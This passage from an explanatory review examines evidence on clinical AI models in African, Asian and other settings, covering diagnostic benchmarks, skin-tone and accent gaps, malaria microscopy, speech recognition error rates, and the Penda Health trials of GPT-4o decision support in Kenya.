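Another problem is the labeling of hepatitis B, which is overrepresented among the viral cases and is often a long-standing infection unrelated to the patient's visit. A patient with both hepatitis B and malaria is labeled viral, so a clinician or model that attributed the fever to malaria would be marked wrong for a sensible answer. The results are also weak evidence about the rarer and more dangerous viruses in the paper's title.

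### Proprietary models on South African hospital records

Luebbert and colleagues tested only open models, partly to protect patients' privacy. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten proprietary models in late 2025 on records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The records combined clinical notes, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports. Pairs of specialists read 300 of the records and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Three language models then compared the ten models' diagnoses and the ward doctors' original diagnoses with those of the specialists.

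| Mean score, 1 to 5 | Diagnosis | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 3.40 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (lowest of the ten overall) | 2.91 | 2.98 |
| Ward doctors | 2.72 | 2.54 |

All ten models beat the ward doctors overall. The researchers chose more than half of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed, but the ward also came last on the 139 cases chosen largely at random. Poor note-keeping doesn't explain much of the gap either. The overall score includes a list of alternative diagnoses, which ward notes often lacked, but leaving that part out only reduces GPT-5.1's lead from 0.85 to 0.80 points.

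The models had an easier task than the ward doctors. They received the record of the whole admission, while the doctors had to make decisions on a busy ward as information came in. The researchers also excluded patients whose history was missing or who had not had an essential investigation, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. Missing information matters most for these patients, so the study can't show how well the models would perform when a history or essential investigation is missing.

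The researchers at first accidentally supplied the radiologists' reports as images too small to read. The models could already see the scans themselves, but supplying readable reports still raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 2.90 to 3.28. Most other models gained less. A hospital without a radiologist should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

The specialists' answers may also be wrong. A more senior group of specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the models and the first specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher against the new answers than the first specialists did. The senior specialists could see the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them.

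None of these specialists saw the patients, which can affect their judgments. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics in which health workers could revise their care plans after feedback from GPT-4. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans written with GPT-4's help, but physicians at the clinics, who assessed and treated the same patients, found little or no improvement. The academic physicians may have mistaken better notes for better care because they had only the notes. The Johannesburg scores could contain a similar error, because a ward doctor may have been right based on something nobody wrote down.

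### Notes from Pakistan and the United States

The Nigerian and South African studies each used records from one country, so they can't show how much worse a model performs when it is moved to another. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested models in both directions between Pakistan and the United States. In each clinical note, the models had to mark every phrase that named a medical problem, test or treatment. Six clinical experts labelled 200 notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network, of which 120 were used for training and 60 for testing. The American notes came from a public collection.

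The F1 score combines precision (the share of marked phrases that are right) with recall (the share of the correct phrases that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GatorTron, for example, was trained on American notes and had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64 on the Pakistani ones, which gives an F1 of 0.58.

| Model | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US, tested on Pakistani notes | Trained and tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani, tested on US notes |
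|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

GatorTron's score on the Pakistani notes rose by 20 points after it trained on 120 other notes from the same hospitals, which took less than an hour and a half of computing. As in the experiment with photographs of wheat, the test stayed fixed and the training data changed, so the Pakistani notes can't simply be harder.

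Pakistani medicine may not have caused the gap, because different people labelled the two collections. One team might mark "severe headache" as the problem where another would mark only "headache". A model trained on one team's labels learns that team's habits and scores lower on the other's. The Pakistani experts could test this by relabelling some of the American notes. The age and source of the notes could also contribute to the gap, since the Pakistani notes date from 2020 and 2021 and come from cancer hospitals, while the American ones were released for a competition in 2010.

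All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The study also tested GPT-3.5 without extra training, and the model's F1 was 0.77 on the American notes and 0.91 on the Pakistani ones. These scores were probably calculated differently from the other models' scores, so GPT-3.5 may not be the best model on the Pakistani notes, even though its F1 there is the highest. Its recall equals its accuracy in all four sets of results, which happens when a program averages over every word in the notes, including words that belong to no phrase. The other models' figures don't show this pattern.

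It is safer to compare GPT-3.5's scores only with each other. It also did better at answering questions about the Pakistani notes, with a word-overlap score of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the American ones. A general model therefore doesn't always do worse on another country's records. GatorTron's score on the same task fell from 0.91 on the American notes to 0.46 on the Pakistani ones.

### Other clinical models moved between countries

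Prediction models that use blood tests and vital signs have been moved between hospitals for longer than language models have. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested a COVID-19 screening model trained in Oxford at two infectious disease hospitals in Vietnam. The model is a small neural network that learned from one hospital group's patients, so its drop in performance in Vietnam does not predict how language models would do. But the study separates several causes of such drops that the language model studies do not separate.

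The Vietnamese database lacked some of the blood tests that the original model used. Removing them from the British data too lowered the AUC in Oxford from about 0.87 to 0.79, a much smaller drop than the move to Vietnam caused.

| AUC of the neural network | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Oxford | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained in Oxford, then in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |

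In Ho Chi Minh City, the AUC was about 0.21 lower than in Oxford, and local training recovered 0.13 of that. The remaining 0.08 may be due to harder cases or too little local data. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and many had other serious infections. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the Oxford model's failure in Ho Chi Minh City. The model flagged 91% of the patients with COVID-19 there but also 86% of those without it. It was still right about 71% of the time because 75% of the patients had the disease, compared with 4% to 12% at the British hospitals.

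A model can also rank patients fairly well in a new country but give them the wrong probabilities. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test of a model that predicts which pregnant women are at high risk. The model was developed on Asian datasets and tested on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. Its AUC fell from 0.964 to a still respectable 0.865, but its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual rate, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. With a gap that wide, a group of women with a predicted risk of 50% might have a true rate of about 27% or 73%.

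Recalibration can correct the probabilities without changing the order of the patients, but it requires local records with known outcomes. It would not fix the model's worst result, which was among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. The AUC in that group was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Being in the top third doesn't mean that a woman has diabetes, although Yesil describes these women as diabetic. The group is small, and the confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.43 to 0.73.

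The choice of training data affected performance about as much as the move to Nigeria did. Models trained on one public collection had an AUC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, and those trained on another had an AUC of 0.816.

### Who gets tested and who has a record

Doctors order confirmatory tests selectively, which can badly distort a model's measured performance. Suppose 1,000 people with fever come to a clinic, and 200 of them have a certain virus. The clinic tests 90% of those with typical signs of the virus and 10% of the others. A model flags exactly the patients with typical signs.

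| Invented example | All patients | Tested patients only |
|---|---|---|
| With the virus: typical signs / no typical signs | 120 / 80 | 108 / 8 |
| Without the virus: typical signs / no typical signs | 160 / 640 | 144 / 64 |
| Model's sensitivity | 60% | 93% |
| Model's specificity | 80% | 31% |

The model misses 80 of the 200 infected patients, but only eight of those 80 had a test. The records therefore make the model look far better at detecting the virus than it is, and far worse at ruling the virus out. Testing a random sample of patients, whatever their symptoms, would remove the distortion.

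The Nigerian study is vulnerable to this problem because 674 of its cases were classed as non-viral only after at least five negative viral tests, and patients who get that many tests may not resemble the rest. The malaria patients could also have had viral infections that nobody looked for. Luebbert and colleagues acknowledge that their negative labels are less certain than their positive ones, and they are sequencing genetic material from negative samples to look for missed viruses.

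People who never reach a clinic have no record. *Maternal Risk Prediction Models in Africa*, a review, found that most of these models rely on past records from health facilities. A woman who bleeds to death after giving birth at home may not appear in those records, though she is one of the people a risk model should help. Hospital records also reflect the mix of patients each hospital receives. The Johannesburg hospital takes complicated cases and the Vietnamese hospitals took patients with severe COVID-19, so neither study shows how a model would perform in a village health post.

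Privacy rules make it hard for anyone else to repeat these tests with newer models. Luebbert and colleagues have published their code but not the full records, which still need de-identification and an ethics and governance review. The Pakistani notes and the records from the two Nigerian clinics in the GPT-4 study are also restricted. *IyawoBench v2.0* avoids this problem by using 200 vignettes that anyone can download. However, their reference answers come from treatment guidelines rather than patient outcomes, and half of the cases are emergencies, a deliberately high share.

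Restricted records have an advantage for testing because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. A hospital could keep its records, run each new model on them and publish only the scores. It could run open models on its own computers if they are powerful enough. Luebbert and colleagues ran their models on servers with several graphics processors, while the clinics that took part had limited resources. Proprietary models usually run on the developer's servers, so the hospital would need permission to send de-identified records there, in many cases abroad.

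## Images and speech

Even a patient's record is written only after someone has looked at the rash, listened to the cough and put the patient's words into medical terms. A text-only test begins after these steps, so it can't show whether a model would fail at them. This is why experts in the TRINDs study asked for images.

Text-only tests can leave out the hardest steps, such as interpreting images. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of American radiology examination questions in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, correctly answered 81.5% of the text-only questions but 47.8% of those with an image. The questions with images may also have been harder in other ways. In a second study the paper cites, several models listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 30% to 49% of 401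 neuroradiology cases, compared with 80% and 68% for two neuroradiologists.

### Skin disease on darker skin

A written case that mentions "an inflamed, scaly patch" doesn't test whether a model can recognize inflammation by sight. That is much of the difficulty, because inflammation on dark skin may look purple, brown or grey instead of the textbook red.

Bhagwat and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026 on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from Stanford's clinics in California. For each photograph, each model listed three diagnoses and scored 3 points if the right one came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing. The photographs were grouped by Fitzpatrick type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) that was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight.

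| Mean score, 0 to 3 | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cancers | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, cancers | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, benign conditions | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.02 |

Gemini was much better than ChatGPT at identifying cancers on lighter skin, but its lead disappeared on the darkest skin. With 48 to 74 cancers in each group, that drop is too large to be due to chance. It might be due to the types of cancer involved, because the study did not separate skin tone from the mix of diseases, and rare cancers are hard to recognise on any skin tone. ChatGPT did no worse on benign conditions in the darkest skin than in the lightest. Comparing the same cancer on light and dark skin would show how much of the gap is due to skin tone.

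Both models also suspected cancer far too often. Gemini listed at least one cancer for 77% of the photographs of benign lesions. Of the photographs for which it listed a cancer, 27% showed cancer, compared with 26% of all the photographs, so its warnings gave almost no information. However, doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, so the benign lesions in this collection probably look more like cancer than those in an ordinary clinic.

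SkinGPT-4, a model built for skin disease, had a similar weakness. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) evaluated it on photographs from SCIN, a collection donated by internet users in the United States. The model's results differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin, depending on the measure.

Photographs of dark-skinned Americans are a poor substitute for photographs of patients in Malawi or Guinea, who may have different diseases and reach a clinic later. *PASSION for Dermatology* (2024) introduced 4,901 photographs of 1,653 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, where there is less than one dermatologist per million people. According to *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), the photographs come from Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania and mainly show eczema, fungal infections,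 scabies and impetigo. The atlas also lists an Indian collection of 5,450 images.

*Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024) used 1,731 photographs of neglected tropical skin diseases (leprosy, Buruli ulcer, yaws, scabies and mycetoma) from a project in rural West Africa. This study and the PASSION paper evaluated purpose-built image models, so we can't tell from their results how ChatGPT or Gemini would do on the same patients.

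Even a perfect reading of a photograph may not be enough to diagnose a disease such as leprosy, because doctors also check whether the patch of skin has lost feeling, which a camera cannot record. *Application of Deep Learning-Based Multimodal Data Fusion* (Minyilu, Yimer and Meshesha, 2025) found very few studies that combined images with other information to diagnose such diseases.

Google's MedGemma can also fail to use helpful information it has extracted from an image. Its image encoder turns a picture into numbers, and its language model writes the answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) trained a simple classifier directly on the encoder's numbers for skin images. On all four datasets compared, the classifier was more accurate than MedGemma 4B, even when MedGemma had example images in its prompt. A small classifier may be the better tool for a clinic that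 only needs to tell a few diseases apart.

### Parasites under the microscope

General-purpose models can identify many parasites once someone has found them. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 49 images of parasites, including those that cause malaria, from Taiwan's quality checks for laboratories. An expert committee agreed on the reference answers. In late 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 75.5% of the parasite images correctly and ChatGPT-4o identified 71.4%. Licensed technologists scored close to 100% on the full set of 177 laboratory images.

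An arrow on each image pointed to the object in question, which made the questions unambiguous but also meant the model didn't have to find the object itself. Models from that period were very bad at finding objects. In *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025), models had to locate cells in microscope images from a text prompt alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode had an F1 score of 0.06 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.03, where 1 is perfect. Reading a malaria slide requires the same skill, though these images weren't specifically of malaria.

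Most of a malaria microscopist's work is also searching. Under the World Health Organization's procedure, a slide counts as negative only after the microscopist has examined at least 100 fields of view without finding a parasite, according to *An interactive mindmap of blood film images for automated malaria diagnosis*. A test that requires one answer about one image is much easier than this search.

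Tests of purpose-built malaria models are often even easier. *Deep learning applications in parasite microscopy* lists many models that used the same 27,558 images of single red blood cells, mostly with an accuracy of 89% to 99%. One correctly classified 99.73% of uninfected cells as uninfected. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 27 of every 10,000 cells from a patient with no malaria. A patient with one infected cell in every thousand would have only 10 infected cells in 10,000, so the false alarms would outnumber the infected cells.

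Scoring whole patients avoids this problem. *Automatic patient-level recognition of four Plasmodium species on thin blood smear* tested a purpose-built detector on one smear from each of 170 patients. The detector was right about whether the patient was infected for 91.8% of patients. The published counts imply that all 14 errors were false alarms, so it correctly classified all 116 infected patients but only 40 of the 54 uninfected ones.

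That could make it a useful first screen, with a technician checking the positive slides. It was much worse at identifying the species. It labelled only 6 of 23 *Plasmodium vivax* infections correctly and mislabelled 8 as *P. ovale*. Confusing these two species is less dangerous than it sounds, because both can lie dormant in the liver and patients need similar drugs to clear them.

### Word error rate

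Speech recognition turns a recording into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words replaced by another word, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

Suppose a doctor dictates these 20 words: "Please start her on hydralazine ten milligrams three times a day and then check her blood pressure again tomorrow morning."

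| Invented transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "please", "then" and "again", and writes "per day" for "a day" | 4 | 20% |
| Writes "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine" | 1 | 5% |

The first transcript has four times as many errors as the second, but all of them are harmless. The second replaces a drug for high blood pressure with a sedating antihistamine. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" in a dose would also count as a single error.

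A test of medical speech recognition should score drug names, doses, diagnoses and words such as "no" separately. *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech* (2024) did this for clinical terms in English speech with 93 African accents. It found that some systems with a low overall error rate made more errors on the clinical terms. Further training on accented clinical speech cut the error rate on these terms by 25% to 34% in relative terms. A 30% cut, for example, would lower an error rate from 20% to 14%.

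### African-accented clinical speech

Research on speech recognition for African-accented English had little data until *AfriSpeech-200* (2023) released 200 hours of clinical and general English speech in 120 accents from 13 African countries. The dataset is in English because that is the official language of medical records in most English-speaking African countries. The speakers read prepared sentences aloud.

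*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) combines clinical clips from this collection with two sets of medical conversations. Its medical part covers about 30 hours of speech from 10 countries. The table shows word error rates, so lower is better.

| System | Clinical text read aloud | Medical dialogues | Simulated Nigerian consultations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intron Sahara V2 | 15.2% | 12.0% | 18.5% | 15.3% |
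| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 12.5% | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 28.5% | 15.0% | 30.8% | 24.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 32.6% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

Whisper-large-v3, an open OpenAI model, has an error rate of 2% on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. Its error rate on the Nigerian consultations was about 16 times as high. Besides accent, the consultations differ from audiobooks in having two speakers, interruptions and medical vocabulary. The clinical text read aloud is closer to an audiobook, but Whisper still got about a third of the words wrong.

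Training on African speech seems to help a great deal, judging by Sahara V2's results. However, the paper's five authors all work for Intron, which makes the model. Intron also produced several of the test sets, so its training data may resemble those tests more closely than its competitors' data does.

The results by country also seem to contain a copying error. Sahara V2's error rates for Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa match its rates on five of the datasets, to two decimal places and in the same order. The medical averages in the table above are consistent with the figures they summarize. Still, someone outside the company should repeat the comparison on new recordings before a hospital relies on it.

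Some systems also produce words when nobody is speaking. Ashungafac and colleagues tested this with clips without speech. Most systems did badly, but Sahara V2 had no false triggers. In a consultation, an invented phrase during a pause could end up in the notes as a symptom.

### Spoken questions in African languages

Many patients will speak to a model in Hausa or Kinyarwanda rather than English. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared written and spoken questions in 15 African languages from 12 countries. The questions are about culture rather than medicine, and each has four options and a picture of, for example, local food, clothing or a landmark. Native speakers wrote and recorded the questions in both English and their own language, whereas most of the multilingual medical tests rely on written translation.

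| Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) | Written English | Spoken English | Written African languages | Spoken African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.6% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 38.6% | 41.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 49.8% | 51.6% | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Gemini's accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points on average when the African-language questions were spoken, but the change varied widely between languages. Accuracy fell from 79% to 57% in Igbo and rose from 62% to 74% in Zulu. A health service in south-eastern Nigeria, where Igbo is the main language, would need the Igbo figure rather than the average.

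The two small open models did little better than guessing on spoken African languages. To find out why, Tonja and colleagues asked models to name the language in a recording and transcribe it. Gemini was nearly perfect at naming the language, while the Qwen models were right only 2% to 4% of the time. All the open models had word error rates of about 85% or more. They probably failed because they couldn't understand the speech, whatever they knew about the culture.

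The instructions to reviewers required the correct answer to be the first option spoken in every recording. Unless the researchers shuffled the recorded options before the test, this would have unfairly raised the spoken scores of any model that tended to choose the first option. The small models' low scores suggest that they, at least, did not benefit much.

These results don't transfer directly to medicine. A question about a festival contains no drug names or doses. The speakers also recorded it clearly in a quiet place, whereas a patient may be breathless or holding a crying child.

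### How errors build up from speech to diagnosis

When a model depends on a transcript, mistakes in recognition and diagnosis add up. Suppose a system transcribes all the key facts correctly for 90% of patients, and a model diagnoses 80% of patients correctly when it has the right facts. If an error in transcription always spoils the diagnosis, the whole system is right for

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72% of patients.

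A text-only test would give 80%. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 72%, since some errors don't affect the diagnosis. If the model still correctly diagnosed half of the 10% of patients whose facts were wrong, the total would be 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 77%.

Getting all the key facts right for 90% of patients requires higher than 90% accuracy on each fact. If there are five such facts and the system gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be right for only 59% of patients. To get all five right for 90% of patients, it needs to be right about 98% of the time on each.

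Multiplying the accuracy of each step doesn't replace testing the whole system. The 80% figure has to be measured on patients whose speech was transcribed correctly, who may be easier or harder to diagnose than the rest. A good test would start with the recording and grade the final advice. The researchers could then give the model a correct transcript of the same recording and see how much the advice improves. If it barely improves, better speech recognition won't help much.

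The same approach works for images. Researchers can give a model the photograph, then a dermatologist's description of it, and compare the two diagnoses. In Johannesburg, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the radiologists' reports, which suggests that it had missed things in the scans.

### Separating the camera from the patient

A model may score poorly on photographs from a rural clinic because of the patients' skin tone, their diseases or the clinic's camera. These factors often vary together. For example, a hospital might take most of the photographs of lighter skin with a good camera, while a rural clinic takes most of those of darker skin with a cheap phone.

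| Invented example | Accuracy, hospital camera | Accuracy, phone | Share taken with phone | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 80% | 60% | 10% | 78% |
| Darker skin | 75% | 55% | 90% | 57% |

The overall gap is 21 points, but it is only 5 points for images taken with the same camera. A developer who saw only the overall figures might collect more photographs of dark skin, when improving how the model handles poor phone pictures would help more.

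In speech recognition, GPT-4o Transcribe had error rates of about 60% in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa and 40% in Nigeria, but only 15% to 16% in Rwanda and Uganda. Ashungafac and colleagues attribute such variation to differences in accent. But the test includes noisy parliamentary debates from only the first four countries, and the model's error rate was 64% on those debates, compared with 25% on sentences read aloud. The type of recording therefore probably explains some of the difference between the countries, and may explain most of it.

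The most reliable way to separate these causes is to photograph patients with light and dark skin using both cameras, in the same light, and compare the results separately for each disease. For speech, people with different accents can read the same sentences into the same phone in the same room. Researchers can then add the same ward noise to every recording to see whether it affects some accents more than others. For scans, they can compare patients who have the same disease and were scanned on the same type of machine.

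If researchers cannot take new pictures, they can alter existing ones. Blurring or dimming a photograph shows how much image quality affects the result for that patient. But darkening a photograph does not imitate dark skin, because it also darkens the lesion and the background.

Bhagwat and colleagues kept each photograph the same and changed only the skin type stated in the prompt, so differences in camera or lesion could not affect the comparison. Stating the correct type did not significantly improve either model's accuracy. Among 97 cancers on the lightest and darkest skin, when the prompt gave the type at the opposite end of the scale, ChatGPT missed 10 that it had previously listed and listed 2 that it had previously missed. Gemini's answers changed about equally in both directions. These results show how a wrong label affects the models' answers, but not how the skin tone in the picture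 affects them.

Researchers can also check whether a model relies on clues from the camera or the room by covering the lesion in every photograph and running the model again. If it still does better than chance, the background contains information that predicts the diagnosis. A chest X-ray model could similarly rely on signs of which machine was used if most of the patients with tuberculosis had been X-rayed on one portable machine.

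Standardised images remove some of these clues, but they also leave out the poor-quality images that clinics have to deal with. *EyeVQA* (2026), a test of 14 models on eye images, gives every model the same question and a standardised image, which makes the comparison between models fair. A clinic with an old retinal camera would still need to test the models on its own images, including blurred ones that a researcher might have thrown away.

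## Clinics and randomised trials

Even when a model reads a photograph correctly or understands a patient's Hausa, it only gives advice, and the patient's recovery also depends on what the clinician, the clinic and the patient do next. A test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores predict results with real patients.

To measure this directly, researchers would need patient outcomes for several models with different test scores. The main studies in Kenyan clinics all used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they can only show whether a model that did well on written tests helped patients. GPT-4o had scored 88.1% on MedQA and 79.3% on AfriMed-QA's expert questions, and it easily outscored local doctors on the questions that Rutunda and colleagues collected in Rwanda. Mwaniki and colleagues found a similar lead for five other models on Kenyan nurses' cases.

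Even in a written test, physicians can fail to benefit from much of a model's ability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 74% for physicians with ordinary resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little.

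### The steps between advice and outcome

A model's advice helps a patient only if the clinician enters the right facts, the model interprets them correctly, the clinician reads the advice in time and acts on it, the clinic has the treatment in stock, and the patient takes it. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, only 26% (0.8⁶) of the patients who needed help would benefit.

Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and a year's internship. Since 2024 they have had a tool called AI Consult, which sends their notes to GPT-4o and shows its advice in the electronic record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe several ways in which the steps failed:

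- In three of 12 reported safety incidents, the tool could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left too early.
- Some officers wrote up their notes late, so a patient could be collecting medicines at the pharmacy before GPT-4o had checked the prescription.
- An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which GPT-4o had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. The alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

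Agweyu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes suggested tests the clinics didn't have or drugs that weren't on local lists. Penda's clinicians said such advice made them trust the tool less, so they may ignore later suggestions that matter.

### Harmful advice and ignored advice

Agweyu and colleagues studied the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in 47% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample, preserving the mix of ages, from consultations in which an officer had requested the most comprehensive advice. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations, and a second physician checked one in ten.

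They found potentially harmful advice in 115 of these consultations. Most often, it recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important alternative diagnosis. Some mistakes involved local conditions. For example, GPT-4o treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi because it is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

Ignored advice was a more common problem than harmful advice. The groups in this table overlap.

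| What happened | Consultations |
|---|---|
| The officer changed nothing in response to the advice | 917 (62%) |
| The officer kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice | 362 (25%) |
| The advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's notes | 118 (8%) |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 (5%) |

Harmful advice reached the final notes in 58% of the cases where GPT-4o gave it, while risks in the officers' own notes decreased in only 22% of the cases that had them. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful than helpful advice.

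The comparison may be unfair to the officers. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen. An officer can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. Ten of the 37 also came from a single reviewer, who may have been unusually strict. Follow-up records showed no patient harmed by the advice, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off with the tool.

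### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. When an officer finishes part of the record, GPT-4o returns a green, yellow or red signal. Yellow offers advice the officer can open, and red opens a warning the officer must acknowledge.

Penda randomly gave the new version to half the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits and had 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, review the notes from 5,666 of them. After a month in which officers got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

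When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

Patients' reactions can also be a misleading measure of care. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

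The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better record-keeping. The largest drop, 32%, was in errors in the patient's history and examination, where a reviewer can't tell whether an officer never asked a question or just didn't record the answer. OpenAI paid for the study, and all but one of its authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

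### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They randomised patients in groups, by officer, rather than individually because an officer who had learned something from the tool could not forget it for the next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

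Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians then decided whether any reported problem was a treatment failure. A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

| Within 14 days | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
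|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio here is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. Because failures were rare, 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures among comparable patients. But the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure.

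### Why the adjusted ratio and the raw rates disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours it. This can happen when the patients in the two arms are distributed differently across clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

In this invented example, the tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at both clinics.

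| Invented example | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with more failures | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with fewer failures | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The combined rate is higher with the tool only because most patients in the tool group attended the clinic where failures were more common. Adjustment largely removes this effect by comparing patients within each clinic, so 0.77 is probably a better estimate than the raw comparison. The estimate is still shaky because the trial had 196 failures across 103 officers, or about two each, which is very little information for working out which officers had more failures than others.

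Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. The US broadcaster NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, but the number of failures was higher with the tool.

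### What a 2% failure rate allows a trial to detect

A trial's precision depends mainly on how many events occur, and only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm:

n = D × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. D allows for the similarity between patients seen by the same officer, much like the correction for variants of one seed case. The trial's planners set D at 1.5.

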